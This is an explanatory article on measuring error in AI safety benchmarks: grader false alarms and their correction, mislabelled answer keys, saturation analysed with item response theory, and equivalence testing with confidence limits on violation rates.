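At a true rate of 20%, the observed rate is slightly too low, because the unsafe answers the grader misses now outnumber the safe ones it wrongly flags. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 17%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this balance point for any grader. In one of its examples, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates the accuracy of systems that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones, so weak and strong systems look more alike than they are.

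A mediocre judge can look good when its errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but these 24 errors shifted the measured rate by only four percentage points. When a chatbot is very safe, the judge has few unsafe answers to miss, so there is little to offset its false alarms.

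### Subtracting the false alarms

Doctors met this problem long before AI testers did, because a screening test for a rare disease mostly flags healthy people. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the share of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is and showed how to adjust it. Their correction is the noise-floor formula solved for the true rate:

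true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the observed rate minus the floor. For the grader above, an observed rate of 2.44% gives 0.0044 / 0.88, or 0.5%, which is the true rate.

The denominator is Youden's J, the measure that *RefusalBench* used for refusals. J is zero for a grader that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often, and no formula can recover a violation rate from its verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable even when J is small but not zero.

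Lee and colleagues apply the correction to language models used as judges. People label a calibration sample of answers that the judge has also graded, and testers compare the two sets of labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The sample doesn't need the same mix of safe and unsafe answers as the benchmark, as long as the judge recognises each kind as accurately in the sample as in the benchmark. In safety tests, this lets testers fill the sample with unsafe answers instead of reading thousands of refusals to find a few. Lee and colleagues show that some rival methods, which adjust the average score instead, become biased when the mix changes.

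Still, the correction can't do much when the observed rate is close to the floor. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. In a calibration set, the model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its estimated floor was 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was lower than that. They applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, using a floor estimated from those three mistakes.

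With even fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction also can't recover missed failures when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged no problems, but human reviewers confirmed 23. With an observed rate of zero, the numerator can't be positive, so the corrected rate is zero or less, even if the judge is known to miss most defects.

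Testers who can read the flagged answers can get a better estimate. The reviewer in our first example read the 10 failures among 500 answers and found that four were good answers and six were real failures. If the grader catches 90% of unsafe answers, there were probably six or seven unsafe answers in total, a violation rate of about 1.3%. This estimate depends only on the grader's sensitivity, not its specificity, and a moderate error in sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimate would be 1.5%.

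Someone who assumed a specificity of 0.98 instead of reading the answers would have calculated a true failure rate of exactly zero, because a grader with that specificity should produce ten false alarms on 500 safe answers. That estimate would have missed the six real failures. The grader's false-alarm rate on these answers was evidently closer to 0.8% than to 2%.

### Rerunning the benchmark doesn't help

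Suppose a chatbot answers all 500 prompts safely, and both the chatbot and the grader are deterministic. If the grader wrongly flags ten answers as unsafe today, it will flag the same ten tomorrow. Retest agreement is 100% and the standard error of measurement is zero, but every reported failure is a scoring error. If the chatbot words its answers differently each time, the false alarms may move to other prompts, but there will still be about ten.

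Random false alarms also average 2% over any number of runs, but they are easier to remove because a grader that flags a safe answer by chance will probably pass it on a second reading. If each verdict on a safe answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the majority of three verdicts will be wrong only 0.12% of the time. But repeated votes by one model share most of their errors, so voting will usually lower the false-alarm rate much less than in this calculation.

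Testers need information from outside the grader to measure the false flags that remain after voting. They can have people read the flagged answers, or mix in answers that experts have agreed are safe and count how many the grader flags.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key creates a floor of the same kind. On a yes/no benchmark where a share w of the stored labels is wrong, a perfect system is charged with an error on each of them. A system that makes a real mistake on one of those items gets credit for it. If real mistakes are no more common on the mislabelled items than elsewhere,

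observed error rate = w + (1 − 2w) × true error rate

If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect system appears to be wrong 5% of the time (a noise ceiling of 95%), and a system that is actually wrong 1% of the time appears to be wrong 5.9% of the time.

It is hard to measure w because people tend to look for wrong labels only where they already suspect them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and asked crowd workers to check them. This gave an error rate of 6%. Experts then checked a sample of the unflagged images and found that about 16% of those were mislabelled too. Since 89% of all images were unflagged, the estimate for the whole validation set rose to around 20%.

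For safety and moderation datasets, the published figures are patchier, and several of them measure disagreement rather than error:

- *LionGuard* (2024), which concerns moderation of Singaporean English, had three crowd workers label each of 11,997 texts. All three agreed on whether a text was safe or unsafe only 52.9% of the time. If every worker chose one of those two labels, any two of them agreed about 69% of the time, so the ceiling for a key with one such label per text would be between 69% and 81%.
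- *ShieldCLIP* (2026) checked automatic safety labels for 1,000 generated pairs of images and captions against the majority of three people. They matched on 86% of captions and 81% of images. These labels were training data for a safety model, not an answer key.
- *VModA* (2025) reports a manual review of two collections of harmful memes. The reviewers rejected the original label for 525 of 683 items in one and 356 of 489 in the other. These counts cover only the reviewed items, so they aren't error rates for the whole collections.

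In *VModA*, reviewers overturned three quarters of the labels, in both directions. Carelessness is unlikely to explain so many changes. The reviewers were probably applying a different definition of harm from the original annotators.

Such figures are also hard to convert into a noise floor. The floor for a very safe system depends only on safe items labeled "unsafe". *ShieldCLIP* sampled equal numbers of safe and unsafe combinations, and its 14% disagreement on captions also includes unsafe captions labeled "safe". If nearly all the disagreements were of that second kind, the floor would be close to zero.

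Some researchers avoid relying on an answer key. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests whether simple changes to an image fool moderation systems. One of its sources is UnsafeBench, which has 10,146 images in 11 categories of unsafe content. Earlier work found that some of these images may be mislabelled, so the experiment checks whether a system's decision changes when the image is altered, rather than starting from the dataset's labels. This measures robustness, but it can't show whether the original decision was right.

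### What platinum benchmarks uncovered

Corrections to answer keys are better documented for tests of ability. For *MMLU-Redux*, 14 experts rechecked part of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Vendrow and colleagues revised parts of 15 benchmarks to create "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect system should be able to score 100%.

The researchers gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They replaced the stored answer if that was the only error, and removed the question if it was itself faulty. One mathematics problem gives the number of cattle stalls as ten in one sentence and twenty in the next. One reading-test question is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because a crowd worker had changed "is" to "isn't" to make it unanswerable. The reading tests also needed longer lists of acceptable answers,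 since the key for one question included "Salma Hayek Pinault" but not "Salma Hayek".

Across the fourteen text benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions but found only 26 with a wrong stored answer. Most of the noise came from questions with no clear answer, which relabelling could not have fixed. On the fifteenth benchmark, which asks about photographs, they discarded 352 of 600 questions, partly because the images came in pairs and one ambiguous image disqualified both. They relabelled the other 248 by hand.

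The effect on the models' failures varied widely between benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of school mathematics problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so more than three quarters of the apparent failures came from flaws in the benchmark. On GSM8K, another such set, about half did. But on the Winograd benchmark, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. Anyone who assumed that the same share of failures came from flaws in Winograd as in SVAMP would have dismissed about 13 failures per model, when the correct number was fewer than two.

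This is the opposite mistake to taking a false alarm for a failure, and it was common. Developers had stopped reporting GSM8K results once models reached about 95%, on the view that the remaining 5% was label noise. After the cleaning, the most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, still made 13 errors on the 2,752 remaining text questions. Most other models made far more. (Current models would presumably do better.)

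Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. Three models made errors on questions about which of two events happened second. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople came second, its reasoning correctly placed the blockade first, but its final answer was still the blockade. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions in the same format, and each of the three models got over 85% of them wrong.

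An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. One problem asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. The model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, remarked that there can't be a fraction of a bus, and rounded up to 738. The error was more common when the answer had few divisors, and the model made it 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

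Writing new questions like the failed one is a good way to tell noise from a real weakness. A wrong label affects one item, so the failure should disappear on a new question with a carefully checked answer, while a real weakness will show up again. Safety testers could do the same with a suspicious refusal or a borderline answer by writing ten similar prompts and having people read all the replies.

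When cleaning the benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues read only questions that some model had failed, so they could not find questions on which every model agreed with a wrong answer key. ImageNet's unflagged images suggest that such errors can be numerous. Some of the cleaned benchmarks also have only about 100 questions, too few to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time.

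Corrections can also add errors. The platinum version of MMLU's high school mathematics questions shares 100 questions with *MMLU-Redux*, and the two agree on 99. On the remaining question, an expert working on *MMLU-Redux* had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### A system card with rates near zero

"A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", Anthropic wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). The company's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, is a recent case where scoring errors could matter a great deal. (Anthropic released a successor in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

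On Anthropic's consumer website, the model gave harmless responses to 99.53% (±0.08) of single harmful requests, a violation rate of 0.47%. The rate was 0.02% (±0.05) for child safety and zero for single messages about suicide and self-harm. The sections with these results don't define the ± or give the number of prompts or the grader's error rate. They refer readers to the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, for the method.

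Because every false alarm counts toward the low rate of flagged answers, the grader can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.47% of the safe answers. Its specificity on this test must have been at least 99.5%, well above the 98% in the earlier example.

That also rules out using the error rate of another Anthropic system. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for misuse. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the benchmark's grader had that false-positive rate, a model with no real violations would have been scored as having twice as many as Anthropic reported. The benchmark's grader probably has an easier task, since most responses to plainly harmful requests are refusals.

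The estimated true rate still depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. The table shows the reported 0.47% after the Rogan-Gladen correction, using a sensitivity of either 0.90 or the 0.78 that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | True violation rate if sensitivity is 0.90 | True violation rate if sensitivity is 0.78 | False alarms among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
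| 0% | 0.52% | 0.60% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.41% | 0.47% | 21% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.28% | 53% |
| 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 85% |
| 0.47% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All of these rows are compatible with the published figure, yet they range from 0% to 0.60%, which is much wider than the margin of ±0.08. A margin based on the scatter of the verdicts would not include this uncertainty.

Anthropic could narrow the range by having experts read every flagged response. If the benchmark had 10,000 responses, only 47 would be flagged, and experts could read them all in a day or two. If they confirmed half, the true rate would be about 0.26%, assuming a sensitivity of 0.90. The company's policy experts did read transcripts from each area of the test, but the card reports their findings as descriptions of the model's behaviour, not as a count of grading errors.

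Comparing two models is safer only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this the judge-invariance assumption. The card gives a reason to doubt it. Without the website's instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, against 96.34% for Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs, where the strict grading often flagged Fable 5.1's advice on reducing harm. If those verdicts are mistakes, the grader's specificity is lower for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because of how Fable 5.1 writes. Applying the same correction to both models would then leave part of the gap.

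Three weeks later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reported another rate slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal drugs. These rates could mean that newer Claude models have become looser on this subject or that the grader penalizes a style they share.

Dismissing the drug answers as noise would be rash, though, for the same reason as with GSM8K. Other results in the Fable 5.1 card are much too poor for false alarms to explain. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, without the website's instructions, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases (±14). Even if the grader wrongly failed 5% of good conversations, that would explain at most an eighth of the failures.

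At the other extreme, Opus 5 and Fable 5 had no flagged responses to single requests about child safety. A score of 100% can't contain false alarms, so only missed failures could make it wrong. Someone would have to read the answers that passed to find them.

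## Can safety benchmarks tell one model from another?

Safety benchmarks can usually tell weak models from strong ones, but many can no longer rank the best models. A model's rank also depends on the benchmark, because safety benchmarks reward different and sometimes opposite behaviour.

### Ability, difficulty and information

Item response theory (IRT) replaces a model's percentage score with an estimate of its ability, which on a safety benchmark means its underlying tendency to respond safely. Each item has a difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it. Each item also has a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. With ability θ, difficulty b and discrimination a, the chance of passing is

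P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A program estimates all these values together from a table of which models passed which items. An item's information is P × (1 − P) in the simplest model and a² × P × (1 − P) when items differ in discrimination. The error variance of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the items' information.

Stanford AIMS Lab uses this to define conditional reliability, which applies to models of one particular ability instead of averaging over the whole group:

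conditional reliability = 1 − 1 / (information × variance of ability)

Suppose a benchmark has 500 equally difficult items, each with a discrimination of 1. The table compares a varied group of models, whose abilities have a variance of 1, with a group of similar models, whose abilities have a variance of 0.25.

| Pass rate | Expected failures | Information | Conditional reliability, varied group | Conditional reliability, similar group |
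|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 125 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 98% | 10 | 9.8 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 5 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 99.8% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | below 0 |

When a model passes almost every item, the information roughly equals its expected number of failures. With only one expected failure, the error variance is as large as the variance between models in the varied group, so the reliability is zero. A negative reliability means the error variance is larger than the variance between models. At a pass rate of 99.8%, a reliability of 0.90 would require about 5,000 items for the varied group and 20,000 for the similar one.

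Lord's formula gives smaller errors, in percentage points, near the maximum score, but the differences between models shrink faster, so models are harder to tell apart there. On the ability scale, going from a 98% pass rate to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to 67%.

### Which safety benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues judge saturation by the top five models, whose scores must be statistically alike and close to the highest achievable score.

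*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. Three of the four datasets that test refusal of harmful requests had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average of 67%, and an answer passed only if two judge models both gave it a perfect score. HarmBench also clearly separated broad groups of models, with those available only through a company's service averaging 78% and those with publicly available weights averaging 51%.

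HarmBench measures more than one ability. Some of its items are direct harmful requests, some place the request in a longer scenario, and some ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues found that a statistical model with a separate ability for each group of items predicted held-out results better than any model with a single ability. The abilities for direct requests and longer scenarios correlated at 0.79, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether an AI model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A developer could therefore move up the HarmBench ranking without making its model better at refusing dangerous requests.

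The research institute Ai2 reports a similar mixture in WildJailbreak, where results on harmful prompts are more closely associated with safety, and results on harmless prompts with general reasoning.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that IRT can still distinguish models whose raw scores have saturated. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written attacks, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of the items, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They point out that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability.

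Those two scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, a difference that is obvious without IRT. It is harder to distinguish a model with one failure from a model with three. If all items were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1, their estimated abilities would differ by 1.1, with a standard error of about 1.15. IRT stretches both the top of the scale and the errors there. It can add some precision by giving more weight to items with high discrimination, but Spagliardi and colleagues give no standard errors alongside the range, so the range doesn't show that neighbouring models really differ.

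### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

Two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute carried out the largest analysis of this kind. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 items in eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of underlying abilities (factors) that could explain the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that define them:

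- Refusal strictness has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, all of which reward refusing harmful requests. At the other end is OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions.

The factor names are only rough descriptions. Do-Not-Answer, for example, consists of requests that a model should refuse, so it is surprising to find it grouped with TruthfulQA. The number of factors is also uncertain, because some statistical criteria supported two rather than three, though all of them ruled out a single factor.

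HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated at 0.89, so a developer learns little more from running both than from running one. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, with coefficients between −0.67 and −0.77. An average of all eight scores therefore counts strict refusal several times, then partly offsets it with the OR-Bench-Hard score.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not report how precision changes with ability, but they did measure how many pairs of models a short test could tell apart. Among 134 models, 40 items were enough to distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs on at least one benchmark. Most of these comparisons were presumably easy, since the models ranged from about a billion parameters to about a trillion. Of the 41 pairs that the test could not separate, 24 were different versions or sizes of a model from the same company. A developer checking whether an update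 made a model safer has to make this kind of comparison. The newest Claude models in the study were from the 4.5 generation, so the study can't show how well the benchmarks separate the best models of late 2026.

Models with the same estimated ability can behave differently. Across the 41 pairs, the two models had different results on a median of 1,052 items. Some of these differences are noise, because retesting a single model typically changed 25% of its results on TruthfulQA and 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. If the other six benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for about 320 of the 1,052 differences, and most would be real.

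IRT estimates for AI models also need caution. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had thousands of items but fewer than 200 models, whereas human tests usually have far more test-takers. When they split the models in half, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

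### How reliable is a single safety index?

An index that averages several benchmarks is useful for ranking models only if they keep roughly the same order from one benchmark to the next. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with six models and four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies of the model.

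The study's first public account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported that the choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variance in results and the scaffold explained 0.4%. It also reported a generalizability coefficient of 0.000 for a combined safety index, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.752. A revised version from October 2026, which excludes some of the data, reports 15.1% for the benchmark, 0.5% for the scaffold, and a coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

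The benchmark's large share of the variance doesn't prevent a stable ranking, because a difficult benchmark can lower every model's score equally. The smaller shares matter more for the ranking. In the revised version, overall differences between models explained 1.5% of the variance, while models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks explained 1.9%. A coefficient of 0.251 means that the error variance in the index is about three times the variance of the real differences between models.

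An interval from 0.000 to 0.879 means that the index might be worthless or quite dependable. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro because it had no valid sycophancy results. The coefficient also depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, and rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark.

The first version overstated its result when it concluded that no combined index of these benchmarks "achieves non-zero measurement reliability". The interval it reported included values that many testers would consider acceptable. Statisticians also usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero, so a coefficient of 0.000 from a handful of models doesn't mean that the true value is zero. The revised version concludes only that the data don't support using a single index to decide whether to release a model. This is reasonable, because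 anyone who bases such a decision on an index needs evidence that it is reliable, and this study can't provide it.

An index can be unreliable even if every benchmark in it is reliable. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the average correlation between the eight benchmarks was only 0.10. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of all eight would have a reliability of about 0.47 for predicting how models would rank on eight other benchmarks of the same kind. Rerunning the benchmarks wouldn't raise this figure, because it is low due to real differences in what they measure. Someone interested only in these eight benchmarks would treat them as fixed and get a higher figure.

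A developer can make an index more reliable by combining benchmarks that agree, but this may make it less useful. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation between the three refusal benchmarks (OR-Bench-Hard, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench) became 0.78, which implies a reliability of about 0.91 for the three together. But the combined index measures strictness, so a model that refused every request would get the highest score. An index that also rewards answering harmless requests would rank models less consistently, but it would be closer to what most people want from a chatbot. The weight given to each behaviour is a value judgement, so it is safer to report the scores separately.

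### Do harder items restore the distinction?

Writing harder items is the obvious response to saturation. If the best models pass 80% of a new set of 500 items instead of 99%, the information in the earlier example rises from 5 to 80, and conditional reliability among similar models from 0.19 to 0.95.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that its standard test of disallowed content no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes, and it introduced a harder set. For GPT-6 Astra, it used conversations built around cases that its existing models had not handled ideally.

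Scores on such a set are weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so a 20% failure rate on the hard set doesn't mean that a fifth of users' requests get unsafe answers. The model that does better on hard cases may also do worse on common ones. How much this matters depends on the hazard. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi cares more about typical performance than about adversarial prompts when the hazard is something like hateful statements, which do little damage if they are rare in practice. But one determined attacker who gets help with biological weapons could cause a disaster, so difficult attacks are the relevant test for that hazard.

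Choosing items that earlier models failed also biases comparisons with those models. Suppose two equally safe chatbots each fail 2% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer keeps only the prompts that the first chatbot failed, the first will score 0% when retested and the second about 98%. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts has a milder version of this problem, because the attacks were designed to defeat past GPT models. The company acknowledges that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps to show whether Astra's training generalises but doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

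Some items are hard only because their answer keys are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged 53 suspicious items in the safety part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a system prefers the better of two answers. One prompt asks why brown rice can't speak correct English. The answer labeled better invents a slang meaning for "brown rice", while the answer labeled worse points out that the question makes no sense. A developer who selects items that good systems fail will collect errors like this unless someone checks the answer key.

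Harder items don't stay hard for long either. Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's test of whether a model follows higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI has also retired two older tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models saturated them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 14 capability benchmarks, notes that replacing benchmarks in this way makes it harder to compare models over time.

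Another approach is to look more closely at answers that pass. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares models' transcripts on questions that the strongest models already answer correctly. The advantage of comparing transcripts in pairs shrank as the researchers restricted the test to questions that more of the strongest models could solve. The method was also designed to measure capabilities, and a judge comparing two safe refusals might prefer the more polite one even if they are equally safe.

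Saturated benchmarks are still useful for detecting regressions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes them as coarse filters that no longer rank models finely. If a developer's previous models passed 99.9% of a test and the new one passes 95%, something has probably gone wrong, even though the test can't show which of the earlier models was safest.

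## How can a claim of no distinguishable error be tested?

Testers can check such a claim by setting the largest error rate they would accept, then showing that the true rate is very probably below it. Finding no errors isn't enough, because testers will also find none if the test is too small or too noisy.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 out of 100 questions correctly. Because their confidence intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to believe that one is better. The overlap is a good reason not to announce a winner, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good. The 95% interval for the second model's lead runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the second model could be far better.

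Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference either. If each model kept its percentage on 1,000 questions, their intervals would still overlap slightly, but the four-point gap would be 2.5 standard errors, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A test with too few prompts can miss real errors. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts will pass a 50-prompt benchmark with no failures 36% of the time. If an update doubles the chatbot's rate of unsafe answers to 4%, a comparison on 500 prompts per version will find no significant increase more than half the time. A developer who hopes to report "no significant increase" therefore has an incentive to use fewer prompts.

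*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists missing statistical tests among the flaws that audits often find in widely used benchmarks for AI agents.

### Fix the acceptable error first

An ordinary significance test assumes no difference and checks whether the data contradict that. Equivalence testing instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as a margin the testers chose in advance. They can claim equivalence only if the data contradict this assumption, so noise makes the claim harder to establish instead of easier. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic drug can replace the original.

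For a single violation rate, testers check that the upper 95% confidence limit is below the margin, since only the upper side matters. To show that two systems are equivalent, they must rule out a large difference in either direction, so the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin on both sides. A 90% interval leaves a 5% risk of error at each end.

With a margin of one percentage point, a comparison could turn out in any of these ways:

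| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Is there a difference? | Are the systems equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.5 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | Yes, but a small one | Yes |
| −1.5 to 2.1 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | Yes | No |

A report of "no significant difference" could describe either the first or the third row.

Showing equivalence usually takes more data than people expect. If two chatbots each fail about 2% of a separate set of 500 prompts, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 1.5 points either way, so they can't pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin even if their scores are identical. Two equally safe chatbots would need about 3,400 prompts each to have an 80% chance of passing. Giving both the same prompts reduces this number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

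Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 on its consumer website, 99.53% (±0.08) and 99.54% (±0.07), would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 points, even if the ± is only one standard error. This assumes that the grader treats both models alike. But 0.2 points is large compared with a violation rate of 0.47%, and the same data could not show that the two models' violation rates were within 10% of each other.

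The margin should depend on how much harm is acceptable, not on what the benchmark can detect. If a chatbot receives a million harmful requests a day, a violation rate of 0.3% means 3,000 unsafe answers. The margin should also depend on the kind of failure. Researchers at Princeton University point out that some failures of AI agents are harmless, such as results in the wrong format, while others delete a company's production database. A single margin for both would be too strict for the harmless failures or too loose for the destructive ones.

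Testers also have to choose the margin before they see the results. Afterwards, they can always find one that is wide enough.

### No failures in 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and none is unsafe. If its true violation rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.3%. A higher rate would make the result even less likely, so 0.3% is the upper 95% confidence limit.

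The rule of three says that if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

A few failures raise the limit considerably.

| Failures found | Upper 95% limit with 1,000 answers | Answers needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
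| 0 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 1.69% | 17,000 |

AILuminate's "Excellent" grade allows violations in up to 0.1% of answers. According to Messing, the official test set has 12,000 prompts, so a system could give 12 violating answers and still qualify. But with 12 violations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the system's violation rate for prompts like these is 0.16%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the system could give no more than six violating answers.

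The rule applies only to independent trials. Ten runs of a deterministic chatbot on 100 prompts produce 1,000 answers but only 100 independent trials, so the upper limit for new prompts is 3% instead of 0.3%. Reworded prompts are a less extreme case. If the 1,000 prompts are ten versions each of 100 originals, and results for versions of the same original correlate at 0.5, they contain about as much information as 182 independent prompts, and the limit is about 1.6%.

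The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If its sensitivity is 0.90, the limit rises from 0.30% to 0.33%. This correction is small, but a grader could miss every failure involving one particular kind of harm and still have an average sensitivity of 0.90.

### A full error budget

Safety benchmarks rarely produce such clean results. Suppose the grader flags 24 of 1,000 answers (2.4%) and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The testers estimated its specificity at 0.98 because it wrongly flagged four of 200 answers that experts had agreed were safe.

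The expected false-alarm rate is therefore 2%, and the observed 2.4% is not significantly higher. A developer might say that the chatbot's errors can't be distinguished from noise. To test that claim, we need to estimate the true violation rate and its uncertainty. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate of (0.024 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 0.5%. The uncertainty in this estimate has three sources.

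- **The sample of answers.** A rate of 2.4% on 1,000 answers has a standard error of 0.48 points. The correction divides by 0.88, which increases this to 0.55.
- **The grader's specificity.** An estimate of 0.98 from 200 answers has a standard error of 0.99 points. An error in specificity affects the corrected rate slightly more than one for one, so this contributes 1.12 points.
- **The grader's sensitivity.** If the testers estimated it from 100 unsafe answers, its standard error is 3 points. But this affects only the few answers that are really unsafe, so it contributes just 0.02 points.

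Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total standard error is √(0.55² + 1.12² + 0.02²), or 1.25 points.

| Source of error | Specificity from 200 safe answers | Specificity from 5,000 safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of answers | 0.55 points | 0.55 points |
| Specificity | 1.12 points | 0.22 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| Total standard error | 1.25 points | 0.59 points |
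| Upper 95% limit on the true rate | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The upper limit is the corrected rate plus 1.645 standard errors. With 200 safe answers, the data are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 2.5%, five times the estimate. Even with 5,000 safe answers, the testers can't establish that the rate is below 1% unless they also increase the sample from 1,000 answers to about 5,100. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% would then pass only about half the time, because sampling error could still push its upper limit above 1%.

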